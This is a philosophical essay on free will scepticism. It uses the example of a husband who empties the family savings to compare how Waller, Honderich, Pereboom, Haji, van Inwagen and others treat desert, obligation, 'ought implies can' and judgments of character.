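The American philosopher Bruce Waller agreed with compatibilists about free will and with incompatibilists about moral responsibility, two popular views that philosophers hardly ever hold together. In *Dennett Review of "Against Moral Responsibility"*, Dennett says he learned more from Waller's position than from the last dozen things he had read on free will, though he thinks it is indefensible.

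Waller set out much of his view in *The Natural Selection of Autonomy* (1998). He thought that people really choose among alternatives and can be deeply committed to their characters, but that they deserve nothing for how they turned out because they did not make themselves. Clark writes in a review of the book, also titled *The Natural Selection of Autonomy*, that on this view judgments of character are "warranted, but not deserved". Evidence may fully warrant a doctor's diagnosis, but it would be odd to ask whether the patient deserves it. In the same way, the empty account and the unpaid rent warrant the judgment that the husband is callous.

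Waller defended the separation again in "Virtue Unrewarded: Morality Without Moral Responsibility" (2004) and at greatest length in *Against Moral Responsibility* (2011). He argued that a person can have real moral faults without being at fault for having them. The husband's greed is a fault, it belongs to him, and it explains what he did. But asking whose fault it is that he is greedy leads back through his father to things that happened before he was born.

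Clark explains in *Singling Out the Agent*, his review of the 2011 book, that Waller accepted the ordinary distinction between people who act sanely and of their own accord and people who act under threat or in ignorance. Waller therefore did not mean that everyone has an excuse. The husband belongs in the first group. His capacities are in good order, and Waller's point is that even such a person does not deserve to suffer.

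Waller hoped that people would admit their faults more readily if doing so did not invite the verdict that they could have done better. He had some evidence from hospitals and air traffic control, which have encouraged staff to report errors by promising not to blame them, with impressive results. Dennett accepts the results but doubts that they generalise. He says that these schemes work because the threat of punishment remains for anyone who abuses them. A controller who hid his mistakes, for example, would lose his job. The evidence does suggest that blame is a bad way to deal with honest mistakes, but what the husband did was not one.

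### Taking charge

Waller also kept a kind of responsibility, which he called take-charge responsibility. He thought it so valuable that "you would rather exercise it badly than turn it over to someone else". *Taking Responsibility vs. Being Morally Responsible* (2011), on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, roughly defines taking responsibility for an outcome as being willing to do the work and answer for success or failure, and identifying with the result, so that one is proud if it goes well and disappointed if it does not.

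Dennett, as the blog presents him, thinks that someone who takes responsibility for an outcome in this way is morally responsible for it. Waller replies with an example in which you agree to organise a conference, book the venue, invite the speakers and arrange their transport. On the day, a snowstorm stops all the speakers from arriving and you have to cancel. You took responsibility for the conference, but you are surely not morally responsible for its failure.

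The story shows less than it seems to because, as one reader of the blog pointed out, people take responsibility only for what is in their power, and the weather is not. A better test would be an organiser who takes responsibility for a conference that then fails because she carelessly forgets to book the hall. Waller would presumably say that she was careless and should put things right as far as she can, but does not deserve to suffer. The story does not support that verdict, which comes from his general argument about luck. The blog adds that the fairness of holding someone responsible depends largely on what would follow from it. If the organiser only has to refund the fees, it is much less obvious that holding her responsible would be unfair.

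Waller can apply take-charge responsibility to the husband, who had taken charge of the family's money. Without relying on a theory of desert, his wife can complain that he betrayed a responsibility he had accepted, and she can tell him to put the money back.

Smilansky, in *Against Moral Responsibility*, a review of Waller's book, thinks that these concessions undermine Waller's position. If most adults can manage their own lives, he sees no reason why others should not hold them accountable when they behave badly. He imagines a baby having a tantrum in a restaurant. The baby cannot control itself, but its parents could take it outside, and if they don't, they deserve at least some resentful looks. A waiter who ignores his customers for no good reason can expect a smaller tip. None of this requires anybody to have created himself. Smilansky complains that Waller sets quite a low standard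 for free will and an extremely high one for moral responsibility.

That is a fair description, but Waller has a reason for the difference. He understands free will as an ability, and a person can have an ability whatever its source. Desert, however, is supposed to justify making someone worse off, so it seems relevant that he had no say in becoming the sort of person who would do the thing. Smilansky partly agrees, since he thinks a life sentence raises a serious moral problem because nobody ultimately controls the sources of his own character. He and Waller are therefore closest on severe punishment, and disagree mainly about tips and resentful looks. Waller could defend the smaller tip as an incentive, but the looks are harder for him to defend because people do not usually give them to strangers to improve their behaviour.

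Dennett suspects that Waller has won partly by defining desert in a way that excludes any appeal to good consequences. Dennett agrees that nobody deserves anything in that sense, but he wants to keep another sense of desert, which he compares to the home run in baseball. The rules may count a 350-foot hit as a home run and not a 348-foot one. No fact of nature makes that the right place for the line, but it is fair because the players accept it. The parking fine in the discussion of basic desert was deserved in much the same way. So Dennett can say that the husband deserves a penalty under rules that people have good reason to adopt, and Waller can say that he does not basically deserve one, without contradicting each other. They still disagree about whether it is wise to keep calling the rule-based kind "desert", when most people will take the word to mean the basic kind.

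### Honderich on moral standing

Honderich was a determinist, but he thought that compatibilists and incompatibilists were both wrong, because each side assumed that people have a single idea of freedom. He thought they have two. Voluntariness is acting from desires one embraces, without constraint. Origination is making a choice that has no cause and yet is within the chooser's control. As Caruso (2018) explains in *Origination, Moral Responsibility, and Life-Hopes*, Honderich thought determinism was compatible with voluntariness but not with origination.

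He used the husband to show how this affects moral disapproval. People's feelings about such a man include a retributive desire for at least his "discomfiture". Honderich thought that this desire depends on the idea of origination, so someone who really comes to believe in determinism should expect to lose the desire, perhaps with some dismay. Another kind of disapproval requires only that the man acted voluntarily, so determinism does not undermine it. In the summary that Doyle reprints, Honderich concludes that "each of us has a moral standing", and that one can still speak of right actions and of good men and women.

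Honderich does not define moral standing there, but he seems to mean how good or bad a person is, judged by what the person has voluntarily done. He says that good moral standing presupposes some kind of responsibility for one's actions. He is stricter than Slote in one respect, because Slote could call the psychotic killer deplorable without asking whether he acted voluntarily. Honderich would have to ask, and he might have to conclude that the killing shows little about the man's moral standing. The husband clearly acted voluntarily, so his conduct does count towards his moral standing.

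Caruso argues that Honderich should have called himself a sceptic about free will because, unlike most compatibilists, he did not think that voluntariness, properly defined, is enough for basic desert. Caruso is right about the logic, but Honderich had a reason to avoid the label. He was much less cheerful about determinism than most sceptics, including Caruso. He thought that people lose something when they give up origination, above all the hope of an open future, and he admitted that determinism had got him down.

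### Pereboom on moral worth

Pereboom has written that he and Honderich both belong to "the Spinozist camp". Pereboom differs from the others mainly in saying exactly which senses of responsibility he keeps. He keeps attributability and answerability, and rejects accountability where it rests on basic desert. So he can say that emptying the account showed what the husband cares about, and that his wife may ask him to explain himself.

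He also thinks that a sceptic can care about being a morally worthy person. According to Trakakis (2007), in *Whither Morality in a Hard Determinist World?*, Pereboom holds that a person's moral worth depends, for example, on how far they regulate their behaviour by moral reasons, whether they are disposed to examine their past conduct morally, and whether they are willing to change when they discover immoral tendencies in themselves. Suppose two husbands each empty the family account. When their wives confront them, one is ashamed and starts to question himself, and the other shrugs. By Pereboom's measure the second is the worse man, although both did the same thing and neither chose to be the sort of person who would react as he did.

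Pereboom proposed this in reply to Smilansky, who had suggested that hard determinists could be purer moral agents than anyone else. Smilansky argued that someone who believes in desert always has at least a tacit interest in being praiseworthy, whereas a hard determinist who does the right thing has no such interest. Pereboom thought the hard determinist would probably care just as much about being a good person, so her motives would be no purer. Trakakis sides with Smilansky, on the grounds that she would at least no longer hope to earn praise. That is doubtful, since people enjoy praise and work for it without first asking whether they deserve it.

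### What each can say about the husband

All six would agree that the husband is a bad specimen, and none would agree that he basically deserves to suffer for it.

| Philosopher | Can say | Gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Spinoza | He falls far short of what a human being could be, and is worse off for it. | Blame, and indignation as well |
| Nietzsche | He is petty and base. | Guilt and merit |
| Slote (1990) | He is callous, and that is a deplorable way to be. | Blameworthiness |
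| Waller | He has a real fault, and he betrayed a responsibility that he had taken on. | Being at fault for his character; just deserts |
| Honderich | He did it voluntarily, and his moral standing is low. | Retributive desires |
| Pereboom | It was his own doing, it shows what he cares about, and he should explain himself. | Basically deserved blame and punishment |

They differ more over whether anyone has something to say to him. People can judge the man base or deplorable without his cooperation, even after his death. Waller and Pereboom, however, expect something from him. Waller thinks he accepted a responsibility, so his wife can hold him to it. Pereboom thinks he owes her an answer, and that how he answers will affect what she should think of him.

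## Whether "wrong" and "ought" survive

If the husband owes his wife an answer, he has an obligation, and some philosophers think hard incompatibilists must give up obligations along with desert. If determinism is true, the past and the laws of nature settled that he would empty the savings account, so he could not have left the money alone. It sounds odd to say that someone ought to have done what he could not do. And if it is false that he ought to have left the money alone, it is hard to see how he did wrong by taking it.

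This matters for judgments of character because some vices seem to consist in a readiness to wrong people. A thievish man takes what he has no right to take, an unjust man gives people less than he owes them, and a disloyal man fails people to whom he has special duties. Dishonesty seems to be another such vice, since bluffing at poker, where nobody has a right to the truth, isn't dishonest. If nobody ever has a duty or does wrong, the husband may not be dishonest at all. Callousness seems not to depend on duty in this way, because a man can be indifferent to his children's hardship whether or not he has a duty to relieve it.

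### Haji's derivation

The best-known argument that determinism rules out wrongdoing is Haji's. Sommers (2009), in *More Work for Hard Incompatibilism*, reduces it to five lines. Applied to the husband, they are as follows.

1. He ought to have left the account alone only if he was able to leave it alone. ("Ought" implies "can".)
2. It was wrong for him to empty the account if and only if he ought not to have emptied it.
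3. So it was wrong for him to empty the account only if he was able to leave it alone.
4. If determinism is true, nobody is able to do anything except what he actually does.
5. So if determinism is true, it was not wrong for him to empty the account, and nobody else ever does wrong either.

The reasoning is valid, so anyone who wants to keep "wrong" must deny either that "ought" implies "can", that "wrong" implies "ought not", or that determinism takes away the ability to do otherwise.

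The derivation needs a sense of "can" that determinism rules out. Trakakis explains that Haji distinguishes several senses, from weak to strong. In the weakest, a person can do something if he has the opportunity and the physical ability, and the husband had both. A stronger sense adds that the result must not be strictly out of his control, and the strongest also requires know-how and knowledge of the relevant facts. A compatibilist will say that determinism does not rule out the ordinary sense, because the husband would have left the money alone if he had wanted to.

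Haji answers with the kind of example Frankfurt made famous. Suppose a man decides to shoot the President. Unknown to him, a scientist is ready to take over his brain if he hesitates, but he never hesitates, so the scientist does nothing. The man could not have refrained even if he had wanted to, and Haji infers that his act was not wrong. Haji thinks everyone in a deterministic world is in the same position. Trakakis objects that there is usually no scientist waiting, and that people often would have acted differently if they had wanted to. The example's support for Haji is also doubtful, since it is strange that a scientist who did nothing could stop an assassination from being wrong.

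As it stands, the derivation removes only the duties that people break. An honest husband who leaves the account alone was plainly able to leave it alone, so the five lines are compatible with his having a duty to do so. People would then have only the duties they keep. To conclude that nothing is right or obligatory either, Haji needs a further premise, such as his claim that right and obligatory acts also require a special kind of control.

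It also does not follow that everything is permitted. If an act is permissible whenever it is not wrong, a cold-blooded killing would be permissible in a deterministic world, and Haji finds that hard to accept. He prefers to call such acts amoral, meaning that the concepts of duty and permission do not apply to them.

### Which premise to give up

Pereboom's first reply is that the conclusion is evidence against the premises. It implies that nothing Hitler ever did was wrong, and he thinks we should trust a principle less if it leads there, however obvious it looked at first. He would give up the principle that links "ought" and "wrong". Suppose you tell a man that he ought not to abuse an animal, then learn that a psychological condition makes the abuse irresistible and that he could have done nothing to prevent the condition. Pereboom is strongly inclined to withdraw the "ought", but has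 little inclination to deny that the abuse is wrong.

Trakakis agrees with Haji that if "ought" requires control, "wrong" should too, and thinks that calling the abuse wrong would be as mistaken as calling a shark attack wrong. But people do say "what he did was wrong, but he couldn't help it", and nobody says this of a shark. However, people also say "he ought not to do that, but he can't help it", so ordinary speech does not clearly separate the two words as Pereboom wants to.

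Sommers, a sceptic about desert, argues that Pereboom's method also counts against hard incompatibilism. Sceptics rely on the principle that a person does not deserve blame for an act if it results from processes that trace back to factors beyond his control. This principle implies that Hitler deserved no blame for anything, which is about as hard to accept as Haji's conclusion. If an incredible result counts against Haji's principles, it counts against the sceptics' principle as well. Sommers thinks sceptics can meet the challenge, but only by comparing the two beliefs on other grounds. These include how hard each is to give up, how well it fits with our other beliefs, and whether we can explain why people would hold it even if it were false.

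Whether actions can still be wrong without free will bears on whether hard incompatibilism is true. If scepticism about desert also required us to give up every judgment of wrongdoing, a reasonable person would have more reason to doubt the principle behind it.

Waller rejected the first line. He held that almost any kind of morality could flourish without moral responsibility, and he denied that "ought" implies "can". His fellow sceptic Caruso, quoted in Morris's *Is Morality Open to the Free Will Skeptic?* (2023), has called the principle "a philosopher's invention infected by mistaken assumptions about moral responsibility". This view has some merit. A bankrupt who cannot pay his creditors still owes them the money, though it seems unfair to blame him for failing to pay. The principle may get some of its appeal from the related idea that blame implies "can", which a sceptic has no reason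 to reject.

Trakakis suggests another reply. If a wrong act is one that has bad foreseeable consequences, and perhaps is also done intentionally, the husband's act was wrong whether or not he could have refrained. This reply works only for people who accept that account of wrongness, and many of Haji's opponents do not.

### Van Inwagen on good advice

Peter van Inwagen, a leading defender of the view that determinism would rule out free will, supports "ought implies can" with an argument about advice, beyond the principle's intuitive appeal. In his example (van Inwagen 2025, in *Free Will and Moral Responsibility*), Henry has promised to feed a friend's cat, but the President invites him to Camp David for the week. Henry asks what he should do. If he ought to stay and feed the cat, "You should stay and feed the cat" must be the right answer. But it can be the right answer only if he is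 able to stay, just as "Try a restaurant in Paris" is no help to someone who has a couple of hundred dollars in the bank and asks where to take a friend to dinner tonight.

Van Inwagen adds a neurosurgeon, Nellie, who would change Henry's mind if he decided to stay. Henry goes to Camp David without wavering, so Nellie never interferes. Van Inwagen thinks that "You should stay" is now the wrong answer, although it would have been right without her. He concludes that if nobody has ever been able to act otherwise, nobody should have acted otherwise, and nothing has ever been anyone's fault.

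Hard incompatibilists can accept that last step, since Waller already says that people have faults without being at fault. The step before it is the problem for them. If van Inwagen is right about advice, and determinism takes away the ability to act otherwise, the wife cannot truly say that her husband should have left the money alone.

### Pereboom's "ought" of recommendation

By 2014 Pereboom accepted that "ought" implies "can" for one kind of "ought", having been unsure about the principle in 2001. Dana Nelkin sets out Pereboom's position in *Free Will Skepticism and Obligation Skepticism*. An "ought" of *specific action demand* requires a particular person to do a particular thing, and it is false whenever the person cannot do it. Pereboom also recognizes two other kinds. An "ought" of *axiological evaluation*, as in "things ought to be different", means that it would be better if they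 were. An "ought" of *axiological recommendation* is used to recommend the better course to someone for the future.

A recommendation still needs some sense of "can", since it would be pointless to recommend a course that everyone knows is closed. Pereboom uses an epistemic "can", which concerns what people know and is therefore compatible with determinism. Suppose the wife sees trouble coming and tells her husband on Monday that he ought to leave the savings alone. Neither of them knows what he will do on Friday, so as far as they know, both courses are open, and her words may be among the causes that determine which he takes.

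Van Inwagen allows for something similar. He remarks that an adviser may have good grounds for false beliefs about a person's situation, so the correct answer is not always the right one for her to give. If the husband was bound to empty the account, the wife's advice on Monday was reasonable but, by van Inwagen's standard, not correct. Pereboom can accept this, because her advice recommended the better course and had a chance of working.

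After Friday the recommendation comes too late, and she has to say instead that it would have been better if he had left the money alone and that he should act differently in future. She is relying mainly on judgments of good and bad. Pereboom and Caruso defend such judgments with the case of a serial killer who has a degenerative brain disease. We might stop blaming him when we learned of the disease, but we could still agree that his actions were morally bad. This seems right, and it is enough for much of what people want to say about the husband. But it doesn't support calling his action "wrong", because on Haji's view a disease that removed the killer's control would cast doubt on whether the killer's actions were wrong.

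### Nelkin's challenge

Nelkin uses Pereboom's own disappearing agent objection against the possible reply that Haji's derivation assumes determinism, to which hard incompatibilists are not committed. According to that objection, mere chance gives people no more control over their decisions. The "can" in "ought implies can" is also about control, because a demand for action must concern something the person can bring about. If mere chance does not supply the control that desert needs, it should not supply the control that duty needs either. Strict obligation would then disappear wherever people lack that control, whether or not determinism is true.

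Nelkin thinks this loss would be more serious than the loss of desert. Pereboom appeals to victims' right to protect themselves to justify the pain that blame can cause, but a right seems to require that others have a duty to respect it. She sees a possible answer. A woman who was the last person on earth would not lose her right to life, since anyone who came along would have a duty not to kill her. Similarly, people might keep their rights in a world where, as it happens, nobody has the control that duties need. But this answer fails if the idea of such control is incoherent, and Pereboom leaves open whether it is.

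Friendship raises the same difficulty. Nelkin doubts that two people are friends if they enjoy each other's company but have no more obligation to help each other than to help a stranger. A sceptic could reply that friends are people who especially care about each other, which requires no obligation. That seems a fair account of friendship, though it makes disloyalty a failure to care rather than a breach of duty.

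She also notices that when only recommendations are left, moral rules become outcomes to promote. Borrowing an example from Philippa Foot, she contrasts "don't shout" with "see to it that there is no shouting", which one might obey by shouting at everyone else. If betrayal is simply a bad thing that there should be less of, it may be better to betray one person to prevent two betrayals. Many consequentialists accept this, but most people who call a man loyal mean that he would not betray someone even for that reason.

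### Reasons that come from wanting to be good

Vilhauer looks for moral reasons that do not depend on "ought". A hard determinist who accepts that "ought" implies "can" must deny that anyone ever ought to do something he does not do. But Hume recognised reasons that come from a person's desires, and Vilhauer argues that a desire to be virtuous can give someone a moral reason to do what he turns out to be unable to do.

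Ability matters less here because a person can have a reason to do something she cannot do. A woman who badly wants to visit her dying father has a reason to go even if, unknown to her, the airport has closed. In the same way, if the husband wants to be a decent man, he has a reason to leave the money alone, although the past has already settled that he will not act on that reason.

If a husband's reason to act well comes from his desire to be a decent man, a thoroughly callous husband seems to have no such reason, and his wife can say only that she wishes he had that desire. People who believe in duties usually think that duties bind even those who do not care about them. Vilhauer's account is therefore better at explaining why good people act well than what has gone wrong with bad ones, although we can still call them bad by the standards of virtue.

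### What people say when they are asked

Whether "ought" implies "can" in ordinary speech is partly a question of fact. Buckwalter and Turri's *Inability and Obligation in Moral Judgment* (2015) reports eight experiments with US residents recruited online. In the first, 80 people read that Walter had promised to pick up Brown from the airport but was unable to go because of either a serious car accident or clinical depression. Participants chose among four statements combining "obligated" or "not obligated" with "able" or "not able". In the accident story 80 per cent chose "obligated but not able", as did 88 per cent in the depression story.

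The pattern held in other stories:

- A lifeguard could reach only one of two drowning swimmers. Of 41 participants, 93 per cent said that she had a duty to rescue both but was not able to.
- A man saw a girl drowning but could not use his legs. Of the participants who read that he had been paralysed since birth, 95 per cent said that he ought to save her.
- When another group read that he was suddenly paralysed, 78 per cent said that he had a moral obligation to save her but was unable to. Of those who answered the same question about a legal obligation, 74 per cent said that he had none.

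In the last experiment, 79 people read about Walter's accident. Of those who answered a question about obligation, 85 per cent again said he was obligated but unable. Of those who answered a matching question about blame, 97 per cent said he was not blameworthy. Buckwalter and Turri concluded that common sense rejects "ought implies can" and may accept "blame implies can". This is close to what a sceptic like Waller would hope for.

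Kurthy, Lawford-Smith and Sousa (2017), in *Does ought imply can?*, suspected that the participants were only summarising the story, since "obligated but not able" describes in order what happened to Walter, who acquired an obligation and then became unable to meet it. They tested this with 123 people. With the original wording, 88 per cent chose "obligated but not able". When the options read "obligated, even if not able" and "not obligated, because not able", only 5 per cent chose the first and 88 per cent the second. When they kept the original wording but put the inability before the obligation, the answers split almost evenly, 47.5 to 52.5 per cent.

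In a second study, participants were asked what they had meant. Of the 31 who chose "obligated but not able" and accepted that Walter was literally unable to go, 23 said they did not mean that he was still obligated after the accident. In a third study, with clearer instructions and only two options, 126 of 127 participants said that he was no longer obligated.

The word "because" might have pushed people towards that answer, so in a fourth study Kurthy and colleagues told 86 people about a playground worker who sees broken glass and is then completely paralysed, and left out the connecting words for half of them. Of those who read the story without the connecting words, 84 per cent said he was not obligated to remove the glass, compared with 88 per cent of those who read it with them. This is good evidence that the original design was misleading. The explanation based on the order of events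 does not fit the man paralysed since birth, who never had the ability in the first place. But when Kurthy and colleagues ran their own versions of four of the original experiments, including the one with the drowning girl, most people's answers agreed with the principle.

Vladimir Chituc, Paul Henne and colleagues published another challenge to the principle that "ought" implies "can" in 2016. In their first experiment, most participants said that a man ought to keep a promise he could not keep, but only when he was to blame for being unable to keep it. This conflicts less than it seems to with the results of Kurthy and colleagues, who claim only that people accept the principle when the inability is not self-imposed. The one clear exception gives a hard incompatibilist little help, because he holds that nobody is to blame for an inability in the sense of deserving anything for it.

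These studies don't settle the husband's case, because he was not in hospital as Walter was. Haji's derivation requires both that "ought" implies "can" and that determinism removes "can". Kurthy and colleagues give evidence only for the first. On the second, Buckwalter and Turri found that only 32 per cent of their participants thought clinical depression made Walter literally unable to drive to the airport, against 100 per cent for the accident. People who hesitate to count a serious illness as an inability are unlikely to count greed as one. In the ordinary sense of "can", the husband could have left the money alone, so "ought implies can" does not excuse him.

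### Morris's dilemma

Morris, who helped devise the test with the judge in the afterlife, thinks sceptics are not entitled to choose meanings to suit themselves. Some compatibilists propose revising "free will" so that it no longer implies basic desert. Pereboom objects that the revised idea would be too far from the ordinary one, that audiences would misunderstand it, and that it would make mistaken attitudes such as the wish for retribution harder to correct. Yet Pereboom keeps the term "morally wrong" while removing desert and blame from its meaning. He has compared the moral worth of people, on his view, to the value we might assign to a car or a work of art. Morris argues that this revision of "wrong" fails all three of Pereboom's tests, since most people who call an act wrong mean, among other things, that the person was to blame and ought not to have done it.

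Morris argues that if the sceptic insists on ordinary meanings, she must give up "wrong" along with "free will". If she instead revises "wrong" because the revised word is useful, she has no good reason to reject a compatibilist like Dennett, who revises "free will" for the same reason. Morris thinks that loosening "ought" so that it applies to determined agents raises a similar problem, because it then becomes unclear why such agents cannot be responsible as well.

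The first option is less forced than he suggests. His evidence that "wrong" contains desert comes mainly from experiments in which people who judge an act to be wrong also attribute more free will to the person and want to punish him. These show that the judgments go together, not that one is part of the meaning of the other. People regularly excuse someone by saying that what he did was wrong but not his fault, which would make no sense if "wrong" already meant "blameworthy". Few people, by contrast, would say that a man committed murder entirely of his own free will and deserved no blame for it. So a sceptic can keep the ordinary meanings and treat "wrong" and "free will" differently.

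Morris's point about "ought" is stronger, but Pereboom has an answer that he does not fully use. He thinks people do not deserve blame because they are not the source of their actions in the right way. He does not think desert requires the ability to do otherwise, so he could accept that the ordinary "can" is enough for "ought" and still deny desert. The obstacle is Nelkin's claim that "ought" and desert require the same kind of control, which is plausible but not obvious. A demand for action is meant to guide what someone does, so it seems enough that he would respond if he cared to. Basic desert has to justify making him suffer for no good purpose, so it is reasonable to require more control.

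### Alexander and Humbach

The legal scholar Larry Alexander (2017), in *Hard Incompatibilism, and the Rejection of Moral Responsibility*, is equally doubtful that Pereboom and Caruso can keep right and wrong. He replies with a story about an ordinary man who wants to punch an annoying colleague in the face. The man learns that nobody will punish or blame him for it and concludes that it is all right to go ahead. Alexander infers that without blame and desert, "normativity completely disappears".

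John Humbach (2017), in *Does Hard Incompatibilism Really Abolish ‘Right’ and ‘Wrong’?*, distinguishes two readings of Alexander's claim. If it means that nothing would be wrong, Alexander has confused the reasons against punching a colleague with the penalties for doing so. The punch is wrong because of what it does to the colleague, or because it breaks a principle that people could not reasonably reject, and these reasons would remain without the penalties. If it means that the idea of wrongness would lose its influence on behaviour, that is an empirical question. Humbach points out that society could still detain and rehabilitate dangerous people, that the prospect of this would deter some of them, and that Norway, with a much less retributive system, seems to do no worse than the United States.

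Humbach is right about the man in the story, who has confused being wrong with being punishable. But his positive case is weaker. He says that we can see an act as wrong without blaming the person, just as we can see hurricanes and falling branches as bad without blaming them. These examples support only the word "bad". Haji also accepts that things can be good or bad in a deterministic world, and his reason for giving up "wrong" was not that nobody would be punished, so Humbach's answer to Alexander doesn't address the derivation.

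### Which words for character remain

Judgments of character depend less on whether acts are wrong than they first seem to. In Haji's own example, Dr Deadly wants to kill her patient and injects a drug that, on all the evidence, will be fatal. But the diagnosis was an innocent mistake, the drug is in fact the only one that can cure him, and he recovers. Haji thinks giving the injection was arguably her obligation. It was also malicious. If an act that was not wrong can show a vice this clearly, the vice cannot be simply a tendency to do wrong.

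How much survives depends on how the dispute over "ought" ends.

| Outcome | "Callous", "cruel" | "Dishonest", "thievish" | "Unjust", "disloyal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Ought" and "wrong" both survive | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| "Wrong" survives, but "ought" only recommends | Unchanged | Unchanged | Survive, but "he owed it to her" becomes "it would have been better" |
| Only "good" and "bad" survive | Unchanged | Survive as names for deceiving people and taking their things | Survive only with new definitions |
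| No moral terms apply to people | Describe someone without criticising him morally | The same | Fall |

The last row shows what follows if Morris is right that sceptics must stop making moral judgments about people altogether. It would still be true that the husband does not care how his children will manage, and his wife would have the same practical reasons to leave him. But she would have to give up the judgment that his indifference is a moral defect.

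Sceptics should worry most about the third row. Haji's argument leads there if determinism is true, and Nelkin's leads there even if determinism is false, as long as people lack the control that duty requires. Even then, "dishonest" remains more usable than one might expect. The husband hid what he was doing because he knew his wife would stop him, and we can say so without mentioning any duty. If he also believed that he had no right to the money, he was willing to do what he himself thought wrong. We can say that about him even if nothing really is wrong, just as an atheist can call a neighbour devout.

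"Unjust" is harder to keep, since injustice is difficult to define without saying what people owe each other. A sceptic in this position could redefine it as favouring oneself at other people's expense. That definition fits the husband, but it fits less well a judge who gains nothing by favouring one stranger over another because she likes that stranger's face.

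## The argument that thinking badly of someone is already blaming them

Some philosophers think that a sceptic who still calls people "callous" or "dishonest" is already blaming them. Van Inwagen made this charge with an anecdote in *An Essay on Free Will* (1983), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. He knew a philosopher who had written a paper denying that anyone is morally responsible. When someone stole some of this man's books, he said, "That was a shoddy thing to do!" Van Inwagen thinks that nobody can consistently say this and also deny that the thief was responsible.

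The outburst proves little by itself, since people who have just lost their books say things they would later take back. But van Inwagen's point is about consistency, and it would hold equally well if the man had made the remark calmly a year later.

Waller answered charges of this kind in his 2004 paper on virtue. According to the encyclopedia's summary, he was responding to critics such as C. A. Campbell, who thought that denying moral responsibility would destroy "the reality of the moral life". Waller pointed out that a Calvinist could judge people by God's law while rejecting moral responsibility. The example is hypothetical, since most Calvinists do hold sinners responsible. People who do not believe in God's law can use some other standard.

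This reply gives the sceptic a standard for judging the thief, but van Inwagen could accept that she has one. He would say that judging the thief by it is a way of blaming him, and that the imaginary Calvinist is as inconsistent as the man with the stolen books.

### The objection step by step

We can call this the collapse objection, because if it succeeds, the difference between judging someone's character bad and blaming him collapses. Van Inwagen does not spell out its premises, but it needs something like the following.

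1. To call the thief shoddy is to find a moral fault in him that is really his own.
2. To find a moral fault in someone that is really his own is to blame him.
3. To blame someone is to hold that he deserves blame.
4. Hard incompatibilists hold that nobody deserves blame.
5. So a hard incompatibilist who calls the thief shoddy contradicts herself.

The fourth line is what hard incompatibilists believe. Most of them also accept the first, since they agree that a person's conduct can show what he is like, so they have to reject the second or the third. Van Inwagen offers no argument for the second, but attributionists, who think attributability is enough for blame, have offered several.

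### Faults that nobody chose

*Involuntary Sins* (Adams 1985) begins with Jesus's saying that anyone who is angry with his brother without cause is liable to judgment. People cannot decide to stop being angry as they can decide to sit down, yet unjust anger seems to be a fault even in someone who never raises his voice. Adams thinks the same is true of jealousy, contempt and ingratitude. In one example, two people have fallen out, and one of them behaves almost impeccably, but chiefly because he wants to be above the other. His fault does not lie in his choices, and if he tries to look humble he only adds insincerity. Adams thinks he is clearly to blame for his self-righteousness.

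Someone might reply that we blame the self-righteous man for earlier choices that made him like this. Adams looks for such choices in a similar case, where you realise that you are ungrateful to a woman who has done a great deal for you, because you hate being in anyone's debt. You may have treated her badly in the past, but that was because you were already ungrateful. You did not fight your ingratitude, but you didn't know about it, and nobody blames a householder for ignoring termites he had no reason to suspect. Perhaps you ought to have known, but you failed to notice because you cared more about having a good opinion of yourself than about the truth, and you did not choose that either.

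This is very like Strawson's regress, but Adams concludes from it that people are responsible for some things they never chose.

Lawrence Blum suggested that we may think poorly of a man for his racist feelings but must not blame him for them, because they are not voluntary. Adams finds this strange. If he thinks poorly of someone because he believes the person's motives are thoroughly selfish, he would call that "a form of unspoken blame". He holds this view even when the person had a terrible upbringing. Alan Donagan wrote that an officer raised in the Hitler Youth might not be culpable for failing to understand his duty to noncombatants. Adams replies that the officer's evil beliefs are part of who he is, however he came by them, and make him "a fitting object of reproach". If he was a victim of his education, people should treat him with mercy but need not pretend that he is blameless.

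Watson partly defended the man with the stolen books. In a passage that Smith quotes, he wrote that to call the theft shoddy is to see it as "inferior goods", the conduct of someone who cares little about standards of excellence in human affairs. Watson accepted that this is one way of blaming the thief, and called it "aretaic blame". But he thought that the speaker need not believe the thief deserves adverse treatment or hostile attitudes. To believe that is to hold the thief accountable, which is fair only if he had a reasonable chance to avoid them. So if the man's paper denied only accountability, he could complain about his books without contradicting himself. Watson in effect accepts the second premise and rejects the third.

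### Asking the thief to justify himself

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon describes a killer who places no value on other people's lives or interests. In a passage that Levy quotes, Scanlon asks "what clearer grounds could one have" for saying that such a man is bad and behaves wrongly. He does not think it matters whether the killer ever had a real chance to become better. A hard incompatibilist who keeps the word "wrong" can agree with this. But Scanlon also thinks that an adverse moral judgment, unlike a merely unwelcome description, calls for a response from the person, such as a justification or an admission of fault.

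Smith uses this idea to defend the second premise. If someone calls you ugly, you may feel embarrassed or amused, but you have nothing to defend. If he calls you selfish, he is claiming that you give too little weight to other people's needs, and you can dispute this, explain yourself or apologise. Smith points out that people often demand explanations for things that nobody chose, as in "How could you have forgotten our anniversary?" or "What in the world do you find funny about that?" In E. M. Forster's *Howards End*, Margaret has forgiven her husband Henry for having a mistress, but he drives her sister from the house for having a lover. Margaret calls him stupid, hypocritical and cruel because he cannot see the connection. Her criticism seems fair even though she is not accusing him of choosing badly.

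Smith says a dog can be vicious without being to blame, because its attacks do not express a judgment that people lack moral value. An ordinary adult's cruelty does express such a judgment, and when we call him cruel, we are partly demanding that he defend it. She concludes that calling someone's attitude bad means saying that he has judged badly, which already implies that he is responsible and culpable. If so, we can hardly say that someone is bad but not to blame.

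She therefore rejects Watson's compromise. If the man with the stolen books was condemning the thief, she thinks, he was blaming him in the full sense. If he was not, he was only grading the theft, as one might grade a badly made chair, and his remark was no deeper than the result of her childhood hearing test. She thinks Watson's distinction seems plausible only because he counts too many things as holding someone accountable, from public censure to the mere judgment that an act was wrong. If she spread malicious rumours about a friend, nobody would be entitled to punish her formally, but she would still be open to serious criticism. In her view there is one kind of moral judgment, and what to do with it is a separate matter.

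### Levy's gap between the bad and the blameworthy

Levy defends volitionism, the view that people are responsible only for what they have directly or indirectly chosen. He counts someone as responsible if others would be justified in having attitudes such as praise and blame towards her, whether or not they should punish her or even tell her what they think. He agrees with the attributionists that people's attitudes are normally their own and that some of these are contemptible. But he denies that all negative assessment is blame. Like Waller, he holds that we can find a fault in someone without finding her *at fault*, and he thinks it is up to attributionists to show otherwise.

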